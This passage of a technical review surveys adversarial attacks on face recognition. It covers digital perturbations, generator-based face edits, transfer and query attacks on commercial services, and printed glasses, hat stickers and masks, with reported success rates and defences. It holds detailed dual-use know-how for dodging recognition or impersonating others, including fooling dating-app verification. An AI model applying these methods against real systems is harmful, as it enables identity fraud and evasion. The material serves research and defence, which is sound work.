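FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the budget and change the score as much as they can within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead looks for the smallest change that succeeds. It minimises the size of the change plus c times a penalty that is zero once the network makes the desired mistake. If c is too small, the attack changes the image too little to succeed, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary, so the attacker searches for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases in the original experiments, that choice gave a result within 5% of the best one found.

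The original penalty compares the scores that a classifier gives to its classes, and a face recognition network outputs no such scores. Yang and colleagues replaced them with the distance to the threshold. In terms of cosine similarity, the dodging attack becomes

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( s(x + δ, r) − τ, 0 ),

and for impersonation the penalty is max(τ − s(x + δ, v), 0). The attack has no reason to push the score any further once it has crossed τ. The result is therefore fragile, and a slight further change to the image may restore the correct decision. The original attack includes a setting, κ, that demands a safety margin. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, κ sets the minimum robustness that the attacker wants.

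Yang and colleagues measured how large a change each method needs. The table gives their medians for the public ArcFace network, in intensity levels out of 255. The typical change is the root mean square over all colour values and corresponds to the ℓ2 norm, while the largest change corresponds to the ℓ∞ norm.

| Method | Dodging, typical change | Impersonation, typical change | Dodging, largest change | Impersonation, largest change |
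|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| BIM | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.79 | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |

For half of the pairs, BIM can dodge recognition without changing any colour value by more than 1.53 levels, or two in practice, because an ordinary image file stores whole levels. The common budget of 8/255 is more than five times what the typical white-box attack needs.

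If the network were linear, one step would work as well as twenty under the ℓ∞ norm. The fall from 1.97 to 1.53 therefore shows that the network is noticeably nonlinear even within two intensity levels, though not enough to stop the one-step attack. Momentum makes the white-box attack slightly less effective. Carlini–Wagner finds the smallest changes, but they are only about 5% smaller than BIM's.

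Impersonation took a smaller change than dodging here, although Yang and colleagues call it the harder task in general. BIM under the ℓ∞ norm also needed a smaller change for impersonation on 14 of their 15 networks. This is probably because the thresholds are fairly low, so photographs of two strangers usually start closer to the threshold than two photographs of one person do.

### Editing the face instead of the pixels

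Image processing such as blurring easily undoes faint pixel changes. Le and Carlsson (2025), in *DiffPrivate*, blurred celebrity portraits altered by attacks that had used a network's parameters. Afterwards, none of the PGD portraits and only 4% of the Carlini–Wagner portraits still misled that network. This fragility is one reason researchers turned to semantic attacks, which change things a person could describe, such as age, pose, expression or lighting.

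A semantic attack relies on a generative model, a network G that turns a compact code l into a realistic picture. The attacker finds a code that reproduces the original photograph, then changes the code instead of the pixels:

x′ = G(l + δ).

The attacker can backpropagate through the recognition network and then through the generator, using the same gradient methods as before. The generator keeps the result looking like a photograph of a face, but not necessarily the same person's face.

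Much of this work aims to protect privacy, and the "attacker" is someone who wants to post pictures without a search engine linking them to a name. *DiffProtect* (2023) searched the codes of a diffusion autoencoder, a network that splits a face into one code for its general features and another for the remaining detail. DiffPrivate's edit mode uses the same kind of network. It blends the user's general code with another face's and adjusts the blend until the embedding has moved far enough towards the other face. An extra term in the loss keeps the eyes, nose and mouth in place.

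DiffPrivate's other mode uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The software runs this process backwards to find a code that reproduces the photograph, then adjusts the code to bring the face's embedding closer to the target's. A mask confines the changes to the face, and a loss term preserves the structure of the picture. Le and Carlsson allowed up to 250 adjustments per photograph. When the attacker had access to the network under attack, the success rate was at or close to 100% for all five networks tested, with thresholds set for a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000. Le and Carlsson list the amount of computation required among the method's limits.

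Two methods from 2026 continue this line. *Flux-Guard* (2026) combines the attack with an edit that the user requests in words, so one process changes both the appearance and the identity the network assigns. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) fits a small add-on to Stable Diffusion for each pair of attacker and victim. Its main loss term is the Carlini–Wagner penalty for impersonation, max(τ − s, 0), averaged over several networks. Two further terms steer the embedding from the attacker towards the victim and penalise any remaining similarity to the attacker. Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average success rate of 84.86% at a false accept rate of 1% on networks left out of the optimisation. They judged image quality with formulas that compare pictures, which can't establish whether people would still recognise the person.

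### BoundStyle and the limits of human recognition

In September 2026, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, introduced BoundStyle, a dodging attack that puts an explicit limit on the edit. It uses StyleGAN3, a generator whose codes allow a wide range of realistic changes. After finding a code for the photograph, the software also fine-tunes the generator so that it reproduces that face more faithfully. The attack then solves

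minimise s( G(l + δ), r ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β.

The attack uses projected gradient descent on the code. It starts at a random point within the budget β and takes 30 steps, scaling δ back whenever its length exceeds β. At every step, the software crops and aligns the edited picture before scoring it, as a real system would.

Shapira and colleagues tested the attack on 216 same-person pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, another public set of photographs. They used seven networks, including one trained with ArcFace and one with MagFace, and set the thresholds for a false accept rate of 1%. After altering one photograph in each pair, they measured robust accuracy, the share of pairs that each network still matched. They also asked 181 volunteers to judge 30 pairs each, drawn from both sets. The table gives averages across the seven networks.

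| Budget β | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face | People, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 99.0% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% |

At the largest budget, the networks recognised about 46% of the LFW pairs and 37% of the VGG-Face pairs. The volunteers did worse, accepting only a third of the altered pairs as the same person. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the drop and describe this budget as a stress test, not a realistic scenario.

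The smaller budgets raise the same doubt. With β at 1, the networks lost 6 percentage points on LFW and 18 on VGG-Face, while people lost about 20. The volunteers were a convenience sample and made mistakes on untouched photographs too, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but people did worse than the networks at every budget. An edit that also stops people from recognizing a face is closer to a disguise than to a usual adversarial perturbation, and a network's failure to recognize that face is not obviously unreasonable. This reading fits the main directions that Shapira and colleagues found among the edits, which were an older look with thinner hair and a beard, a younger look with smoother skin, and changes in lighting, nose shape, head pose and face width.

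DiffPrivate gave the opposite result. When Shapira and colleagues capped the change to the code, the networks' average robust accuracy at the highest cap was 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face, but people still recognised 47% of the pairs. Part of this gap probably comes from pixel noise that DiffPrivate adds along with the visible edit. Filters and other noise-removal methods raised the networks' robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 percentage points, compared with at most 6 for BoundStyle. DiffPrivate's changes also contain more fine detail, where such noise would appear. Le and Carlsson had found their method far more robust, with 97% of altered celebrity portraits still working after JPEG compression. They did not cap the edits in this way, which may partly explain the difference.

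BoundStyle is also much faster, taking 8.3 seconds per image on one graphics processor compared with 79.1 seconds for DiffPrivate. With both limited to six seconds, DiffPrivate left a ResNet network's accuracy on LFW at 98.6%, while BoundStyle at its largest budget lowered it to 50.9%. Most of BoundStyle's effect comes in its first three steps, which lower the same network's accuracy to 51%. The next 27 lower it only to 40%, and DiffPrivate has barely affected the network after ten steps. Shapira and colleagues wanted a fast attack for defence, because adversarial training needs new attacked images throughout.

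## Digital attacks on systems the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can develop an attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target, or query the target directly. Either way, success depends heavily on details such as how the target crops face images, its match threshold and the information it returns.

### Transfer from a surrogate network

Ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of a picture, which helps a perturbation computed on one to fool another. Face recognition networks overlap less in the regions they rely on. Yang and colleagues drew attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a network's output, and found that the maps for the same photograph differed between networks. A perturbation tailored to the regions the surrogate relies on may therefore have little effect on the target.

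Their remedy, landmark-guided cutout, hides part of the face at every step of the attack. Software locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose, picks four at random and blacks out a 7-by-7-pixel square around each. The attack is otherwise BIM with momentum, but it computes the gradient on the masked picture, ∇D(M_t · x_t, r), where M_t is 0 inside the squares and 1 elsewhere. The squares cover at most 1.6% of a 112-by-112 crop, but they move at every step, so the perturbation can't rely on a few features that only the surrogate uses. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their 15 networks in turn and tested them on the other 14, with a budget of 8/255. These perturbations transferred better than those from FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum, and better than those made by blacking out random places. They transferred most easily between networks of similar design, and also among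 those trained with additive margins.

Yang and colleagues computed changes to LFW photographs using four public networks, then sent the altered photographs to two commercial services. Microsoft's service gave the wrong answer in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service was fooled less often, but the researchers still did not consider it reliable. An attacker could therefore fool a commercial network without first testing any pictures on it. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves for the best accuracy on LFW, so these percentages are not failure rates for a product in use. A customer worried about impostors would probably set a stricter threshold and see fewer impersonations succeed.

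A perturbation that fools many surrogates at once is more likely to fool an unknown network. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, make the extra surrogates from one public network. The public version usually lacks the final layer with the identity centres, so an attacker can't simply resume the training. Zhou and colleagues attach a new, random final layer and train two versions with the ArcFace loss, one starting from the public parameters and the other from random ones. They save copies of both during training, and the attack lowers the average distance to the victim over all the copies. At each step, it also adds small changes to the signals inside every copy that work against the attack, so the perturbation has to succeed despite them.

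The method is called diverse parameters augmentation. In the main test, the surrogate was MobileFace, a small network designed for phones, and the attacker tried to impersonate people from LFW with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table gives success rates at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Attack computed on MobileFace | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public network alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
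| Best earlier method (random resizing and padding) | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Saved copies only | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| Saved copies with the internal changes | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Without the intermediate copies, using only the starting network and the two final versions, success fell from 35.9% to 20.3% on IR152 and from 67.9% to 33.6% on FaceNet. In the top row, the same pictures fooled one network in almost three quarters of cases and another in one of 19. An attacker who can't try the target beforehand doesn't know which of these networks the target resembles. The targets were also research networks, and the attacker had to train two face recognition networks first.

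LFW probably also makes transfer attacks look more effective than they are. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on LFW and on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. At the larger of their two budgets, 99.8% of the dodging attacks succeeded on the surrogate for both sets. On a second network, 87.6% of the LFW attacks still worked, but only 5.3% of the FairFace attacks did. More than three quarters of the faces in LFW and in a common training set are white, compared with less than a quarter in FairFace. Kim and colleagues infer that two networks can represent familiar kinds of faces similarly but differ on kinds that were rare in training. If they are right, a success rate measured on LFW is a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a system with a more varied population.

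### When the system crops the face differently

Even an attacker who guesses the right network may not know how the system prepares the picture. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target and varying only the preprocessing. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks: BIM with momentum and two privacy tools, LowKey and TIP-IM. The target then found the faces with one of seven detectors, each of which draws its own box around the face.

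When the attack and the target used the same detector, at least 99% of the dodges succeeded. LowKey pictures computed for the Centerface detector succeeded less often with the other six detectors, from 84% of the time with the most favourable to 22% with OpenCV, the largest drop in the study. Success rates fell little for other combinations. LowKey pictures computed for the MTCNN detector succeeded at least 94% of the time with every detector except OpenCV, where the rate was 66%. Success tended to fall more when the crops overlapped less, but in the case that Croft and colleagues analysed, overlap explained only 15% of the variation. They set the thresholds for a false accept rate of 5%, which is very lax, and stricter thresholds would have made all these dodges easier.

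The method of shrinking the photograph to the network's input size mattered much less. Croft and colleagues compared four common methods and concluded that a mismatch between the attacker's method and the target's has no significant effect. One exception in their results was BIM with momentum, when computed through nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging several. The altered picture kept a similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 to the original, whichever method the target used. This looks more like a failure of the attack itself than an effect of mismatch. The study did not test the effect of alignment, because the photographs were already aligned.

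The perturbation can also shift the crop it depends on. Croft and colleagues had cropped each altered photograph using the box detected in the original, whereas a real system would run its detector on the altered photograph. When they did this, the new boxes overlapped the original ones by 93 or 94% on average. For LowKey, this small shift raised the similarity between the altered photograph and its original from −0.58 to −0.30, undoing part of the attack even though the system had not changed.

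An attacker who doesn't know how a system crops faces can average over several possible crops. Croft and colleagues computed each step of the attack from nine versions of the picture, five with different crops and four with different resizing. This raised the success rate of LowKey, when prepared with MTCNN and tested against OpenCV, from 66% to 90%. The crops came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the gain against a private detector may be smaller. Keeping the detector secret seems to give a system some protection, but less against attackers who take this precaution.

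### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker who can query the system doesn't have to rely on resemblance between networks. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) showed that the answers "same person" and "different person" alone are enough for an attack. Small changes to an ordinary photograph almost never flip the answer, so the search starts from a picture that already produces the wrong one. For impersonation this is the victim's own photograph, and for dodging it is random noise. The attack then changes this picture step by step to resemble the photograph the attacker wants to disguise, and keeps a change only if the picture gets closer to that photograph and the system still gives the wrong answer.

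Purely random steps would take far too long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original image, so a step nearly always increases the distance to it. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of an improvement is at most proportional to 1/n², where n is the number of colour values. They therefore bias every step towards the original image. They also search a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points, enlarge the result, and favour the places where earlier changes succeeded. The method is called an "evolutionary attack" because each candidate replaces its parent only if it does better.

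The next table shows the size of the change that remained in attacks on an ArcFace network using LFW pairs. The values are typical changes in intensity levels out of 255, converted from the average squared errors that Dong and colleagues report. The boundary attack is an earlier method that takes random steps along the edge of the region where the system's output is wrong.

| Queries | Evolutionary, dodging | Evolutionary, impersonation | Boundary, dodging | Boundary, impersonation |
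|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

After 100,000 queries, the change to the image is about as faint as those that white-box attacks need. The new method's advantage is in the first 10,000 queries, when it reaches a nearly invisible change several times faster. Dong and colleagues also attacked a real face verification service, identified in the poster for their paper as the one on Tencent's AI Open Platform.

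The picture matched from the start, so these queries only make it less conspicuous. If nobody looks at the submitted picture, an impostor gains nothing from the queries and could send the victim's photograph unaltered. The attack is a threat mainly where a person also checks the image, or where somebody wants to post a normal-looking photograph that a search engine won't recognise.

Repeated querying is also easy to notice, and *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) gives this as one reason to seek methods that need fewer queries. Each picture differs only slightly from the last successful one, so the provider's log fills with near-copies of a single image. Kim and colleagues cite detectors built to catch queries that adapt to earlier answers. A limit on attempts would be simpler, since locking an account after five failures stops the search before it can make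 progress. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but sending thousands this way soon becomes laborious.

### A fixed batch of comparisons

The method of Kim and colleagues gives such detectors much less evidence. The attacker has the system compare the target's photograph with 100 face images prepared in advance, so no image depends on the result for another. But the system must return similarity scores, not just a yes or no. The attacker uses the 100 scores to generate a face that the system matches to the target, although it may show a person of another gender or race.

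The method depends on a fact about high-dimensional spheres. Let u be the target's embedding, a vector of length one with d coordinates, and suppose the attacker can only produce embeddings within some k-dimensional part of the space. Choose the axes so that this part consists of the first k coordinates. The closest the attacker can get to u is to keep its first k coordinates, set the others to zero and stretch the result p back to length one, which gives v = p / ‖p‖. The cosine similarity between the two is then

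u · v = (u · p) / ‖p‖ = ‖p‖² / ‖p‖ = ‖p‖,

and its square is u₁² + … + u_k². The squares of all d coordinates add up to one. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d, so the first k average k/d in total, and the typical similarity is close to

√(k/d).

With k = 128 and d = 512, this similarity is √(128/512) = 0.5, an angle of 60°. Kim and colleagues prove that the squared similarity follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, which here puts about 95% of targets between 56° and 64°. The match threshold for the public ArcFace network is about 73°, so a face confined to a quarter of the dimensions would still pass as the target.

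More generally, the attacker needs at least dτ² dimensions, where d is the total number of dimensions and τ is the threshold. At the public ArcFace threshold of 0.28, that is 41 of 512 dimensions. A single random direction would give a similarity of only about 0.04.

The geometry so far holds for any k directions, but the attack also needs directions that keep the generated face within a chosen group, such as women. Kim and colleagues computed the principal components of the embeddings of many faces that share an attribute. These are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They then used an inverse model, a network that generates a face from an embedding, to produce faces from mixtures of these directions. The faces kept the shared attribute for gender and for several racial groups, but less reliably for young children and for people wearing hats. Kim and colleagues conclude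 that their conjecture about such attribute regions is true. Their evidence, a set of example pictures and the success of the attack, shows that the conjecture is useful but doesn't prove it.

The attacker can't read the target's embedding inside a commercial system, so they use the target's similarity scores against 100 prepared faces instead. Each score measures how far the target's embedding lies in the direction of one prepared face. The attacker combines their own network's embeddings of the prepared faces in proportion to the scores and passes the result to the inverse model. This works only if combining the same faces in the same proportions represents a similar person in both networks. The method also needs a correction, because the prepared faces' embeddings are not exactly perpendicular in the target system. Computing the correction requires comparing all the prepared faces with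 each other, which takes up to 10,000 comparisons. The attacker does this once per service rather than once per victim, but the headline figure of 100 images doesn't include these comparisons.

Kim and colleagues tested Amazon's face comparison service by generating male faces to match photographs of women from FairFace. An attack succeeded if the service both accepted the match and classified the generated face as male. The success rate was 93.87% at the default threshold of 0.8 and 13.70% at 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Without the correction, the rates dropped to 69.33% and 0.41%. When the attacker sent no queries and relied on transfer, almost no attacks on these targets succeeded.

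Results varied with the targets and the inverse model. On 500 celebrities, 92% to 99% of the generated faces passed at the default threshold, and 9% to 41% passed at a threshold of 0.99. The celebrity set could include people who already had the chosen attribute, which makes the task easier. Tencent's service resisted the attack better, at least on LFW, where 56% to 82% of the faces passed at the lower of the two thresholds tested. In that test, transfer without queries succeeded more often on white faces than the query attack did (92% against 82%).

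The gap between the two Amazon thresholds may be the most useful result for deployed systems, because customers can change the threshold. The tests covered a comparison service that accepts image files, with no camera or liveness check. An attacker needs a photograph of the target to obtain the scores, and that photograph would normally match better than the generated face. The method therefore adds little for someone who only wants to get past an unattended upload page. It matters more when the attacker wants a picture that people see as one person but the system matches to another.

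Kim and colleagues generated faces from their own selfies, some of another gender, and used them as profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then went through the apps' live face verification as themselves and received the badges that mark a profile as verified. Bumble and Badoo are publicly known to use Amazon's technology. Tinder has not confirmed what it uses, and the attack only partly worked there. The liveness checks worked correctly, since a live person was in front of the camera, but the face comparison wrongly matched that person to the generated profile picture. This could help a romance fraudster, but it is not the same as getting into someone else's account. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate.

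Kim and colleagues also consider defences. A service could return only yes or no, but they argue that this may conflict with rights to an explanation under European law. That seems doubtful, since an explanation need not be a numerical score. Adding noise to the scores would weaken the attack but reduce accuracy. Raising the threshold on an existing network increases the number of comparisons the attacker needs, but also causes the system to reject more genuine users.

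As an alternative, they trained a prototype that keeps each person's embeddings closer together, which allows a threshold of 0.3 to 0.4, where comparable networks use about 0.2. The share of generated male faces that matched their LFW targets fell from 99.6% on a network of the same design to 6.0%. This is probably because the prototype arranges faces differently from the attacker's own network, so scores no longer carry over between the two. Kim and colleagues suggest the same reason for the attack's failure against adversarially trained networks. The higher threshold alone doesn't explain the drop, because 100 directions give a typical similarity of 0.44, which is still above it.

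## Printed glasses, hats, stickers and masks

The attacks described so far alter an image file. An attacker in front of a camera at a door or in a street cannot do that and has to change what the camera records. Makeup, projected light and 3D-printed shapes can do this, but research began with a simpler method, in which the attacker prints and wears a computed pattern.

### Why faint noise does not survive printing

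*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) began with an ordinary digital attack, which could change any pixel of the face, on a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. For 20 faces, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 intensity levels out of 255. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the change.

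An error of that size does not necessarily defeat the attack, because random errors mostly cancel while the attacker's changes add up. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *ADVHAT*, describe an earlier experiment in which printed adversarial images, photographed with a phone, still fooled an ordinary image classifier. But some of these errors are systematic. A printer shifts whole ranges of colour in the same direction, and the ink and camera lens blur neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. A face is also harder to print on than paper. Sharif and colleagues doubted that anyone could alter skin in exactly the way the attack requires. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues add that whole-image noise also covers the background, which a wearer can't change.

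### An objective for a printed object

Sharif and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the perturbation to be faint and rewrote the attacker's objective. They restricted the attack to a pair of thick spectacle frames, which take up about 6.5% of the aligned image. In the patch formula given earlier, the mask M covers the frames, and the attacker can choose any colours p inside it.

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on another in which the wearer has turned slightly or smiled. The attack therefore looks for a single pattern that works on every photograph in a set X of the wearer. Because glasses also slip, the software randomly shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees at every step of the computation. In the general method, called expectation over transformation, the attacker lists the changes that the object is likely to undergo, such as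 shifts, turns and changes in brightness, and optimises the average result over random draws from the list.

Write x_t for photograph x with the pattern pasted on after a random transformation t. For a network that compares embeddings, the dodging objective is

minimise over p: average of s(x_t, r) + κ₁ · TV(p) + κ₂ · NPS(p),

where the average runs over the photographs and the transformations, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the weights of two penalties on the pattern. For impersonation, −s(x_t, v) replaces s(x_t, r). Sharif and colleagues attacked networks that choose among a fixed list of people, so they used the probability of an identity in place of the similarity.

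The first penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ).

Cameras seldom capture extreme jumps between adjacent pixels accurately, and smooth patterns look more natural. If all the rows of a pattern are identical, a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 adds 4 to the total, while one that rises evenly from 0 to 1 adds 1. A row with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 also adds only 1, so the penalty mainly removes speckle and can leave a single clean edge in place.

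The second penalty, the non-printability score, deals with the limited range of colours that a printer can produce. For a pixel of colour c, it is the product of the distances to a set P of printable colours:

NPS(c) = Π_{q ∈ P} |c − q|,

and the pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. An exact match with any printable colour makes the product zero. If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 would score 0, one of 0.5 would score 0.09 and pure white would score 0.16. Sharif and colleagues found the printable colours by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They also recorded how the printer changed each colour, so that they could request a different one that would come out right.

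This last penalty may be unnecessary. Komkov and Petiushko dropped it because it made no difference in their experiments, and two other teams avoided the problem by printing in grey.

### Three people in computed glasses

In the 2016 study, three of the researchers wore the glasses. They attacked two networks whose parameters they had, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers. The team took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without exterior windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Without the glasses, the networks recognised all three in every photograph.

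The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts as a success only if the network gave the target a probability above a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

| People known | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
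| 10 | Woman, 24 | 97.2% | Man, 24 (a fellow wearer) | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The 80% in the third row required larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. With the normal frames, the younger man failed to dodge the smaller network in every photograph. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

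Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of attacker and target, and two of the six targets were hard to impersonate. A 16% success rate would still be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, since ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. With the threshold, none of the photographs in the sessions against those two targets would have opened the door, but the smaller network then accepted only 92% of genuine photographs.

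In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same team, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, later replaced the two hand-written penalties with a neural network that generates glasses. They trained this generator against a second network that learned to distinguish its patterns from those of real glasses. The generator had to produce patterns that both looked real and fooled the face recognition network.

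The same three people wore the new glasses in tests against four networks, this time moving their heads up and down, sideways and in a circle. On average, they avoided recognition in 97% of video frames and impersonated their targets in 68%. The 68% figure overstates the method's success because the team picked another target at random whenever an impersonation failed, and one attack needed four targets. Counting only high-confidence matches lowers the impersonation average to 37%.

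The team also repeated the 2016 attack in the new trial. Its average dodging rate fell from 96% in 2016 to 67%, and its impersonation rate fell from 68% to 31%. In 2016 the younger man dodged the 143-person network in every photograph, but in 2018 glasses made by the same method failed in every frame against the comparable network. The most likely reason is that the new networks were trained on images that included patterned glasses. The team had added these because ordinary patterned glasses, not designed to mislead, had caused errors in 27% of tests on the 143-person network.

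Sharif and colleagues also varied the lighting from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Wearers of the generated glasses still dodged recognition in 96% of frames, but this depended on training that modelled how light changes the printed colours. Without that step, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success on two of the networks. On the other two, which had a different design, tilting it up or down by the same amount tripled the odds.

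The glasses are conspicuous, though less so than earlier ones. In an online study, 301 people judged whether glasses patterns were real from flat drawings, without seeing the glasses on a face. They judged 61% of the real patterns to be real, compared with 47% of the generated ones and about a third of those made by the 2016 method.

### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko applied the idea to an embedding network, a public 100-layer ArcFace model. Their attack, AdvHat, uses a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. A flat sticker bends around the forehead, so they simulated the bend by wrapping the pattern onto a parabolic surface,

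z = a · x²,

where x runs across the sticker and z is the depth. The formula for the new positions preserves the sticker's length, since paper does not stretch. The software then tilts the sticker, pastes it onto a photograph of 600 by 600 pixels and shrinks the result to the 112-by-112 crop that the network expects. The order matters. Shrinking mixes the sticker's edge with the surrounding pixels, as a real system would, and pasting the sticker onto the small crop would miss this. At every step, the attack averages the gradient over copies with slightly different bends, tilts and positions.

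Komkov and Petiushko tested the sticker on ten people aged 5 to 36, who faced the camera in even light. They compared each person's stored photograph with one in a plain hat and one with the sticker on the hat. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5, and only one person's similarity stayed above 0.2. The two smaller drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was already lower in the plain hat, so there was less to remove. Two children are too few to show whether the attack works less well on children.

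They reported similarity scores instead of a success rate, because a success rate would depend on the threshold. In one identification test, ArcFace's threshold rose from 0.328 to 0.823 as the permitted rate of false matches fell from 10% to 0.1%. A sticker that lowers the similarity to 0.4 would fail at 0.328 but succeed at 0.823. With the similarity scores, readers can apply their own threshold. For nine of the ten people, the similarity fell below 0.2, under even the lenient threshold of 0.28 that Yang and colleagues used for their ArcFace model.

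Four of the ten then wore their stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The similarities rose, but the attack still worked. It was strongest when the wearer leaned forward and the camera saw the whole sticker, and it weakened as the head tipped back. Komkov and Petiushko call this test too small for firm conclusions. When the software set the sticker's position, it always moved the sticker down towards the eyes, and they thought the finished patterns looked like raised eyebrows.

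### Patches on the face

Two later studies of the same family of ArcFace networks also found that attacks worked best near the eyes and eyebrows. In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) tried grey patterns on glasses, the forehead and the nose. They measured how each surface bends by photographing a printed chessboard placed on it. Two of the authors played the attacker and tried to impersonate another person. Before the attack, the wearer's similarity to his own stored photograph was 0.65 to 0.70, and his similarity to the target was below 0.30.

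Their measurements for the glasses show where a physical attack loses its strength. The table gives average similarities.

| Photographs | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the pattern | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| New, with the pattern added by software | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| New, with the printed glasses | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The attack lost most of its effectiveness before printing, because the pattern fitted the 14 photographs used to compute it and worked much less well on other photographs of the same person. Printing reduced the similarity to the target by a further 0.09 and hardly affected the similarity to the wearer. More varied photographs would probably help an attacker more than a better printer.

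The printed glasses made the wearer look more like the target than like himself. With a threshold of 0.28, an average photograph would match both people, but with 0.38 it would match neither, so the attack would hide the wearer's identity without impersonating the target. The forehead patch gave similar results, though the test included only five photographs with the glasses and three with the patch. The nose patch did not work in print.

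In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) computed a grey forehead patch without using ArcFace's parameters. They added soft blobs to a blank rectangle one at a time and kept those that most reduced ArcFace's similarity scores. Ten people then walked towards a camera for a minute in indoor light and again in daylight, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The system searched for each face among public photographs of other people and ten reference photographs of each participant. ArcFace misidentified 63% to 72% of the frames. FaceNet, which the team had not used to build the patch, misidentified 92% to 99%. The team lists indoor-only testing as a limitation, which conflicts with the daylight results.

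A digital test on LFW photographs helps to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the forehead:

| Forehead patch | ArcFace fooled | FaceNet fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Nearly all the effect on ArcFace comes from the computed pattern, whereas another person's forehead produces most of the effect on FaceNet. The high rate on FaceNet is therefore better evidence of that network's weakness than of how well the pattern transfers. Allowing colour reduced success on ArcFace to 70.1%, perhaps because the search then has many more values to set.

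### Fabric masks

The largest of these trials used face masks, which became common during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed one pattern for all wearers instead of one for each. They used 500 photographs of 100 people and a 3D model of each face, so that the simulated mask followed the nose and cheeks. They then printed the pattern on fabric and paper.

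Thirty people walked down a long corridor seven times, past a network camera connected to the ArcFace model that the team had used to compute the pattern. The team set the threshold at 0.38 to give a false accept rate of 1% on masked faces. The stored embeddings also accounted for masks, which made the system harder to fool. The table gives the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the wearer.

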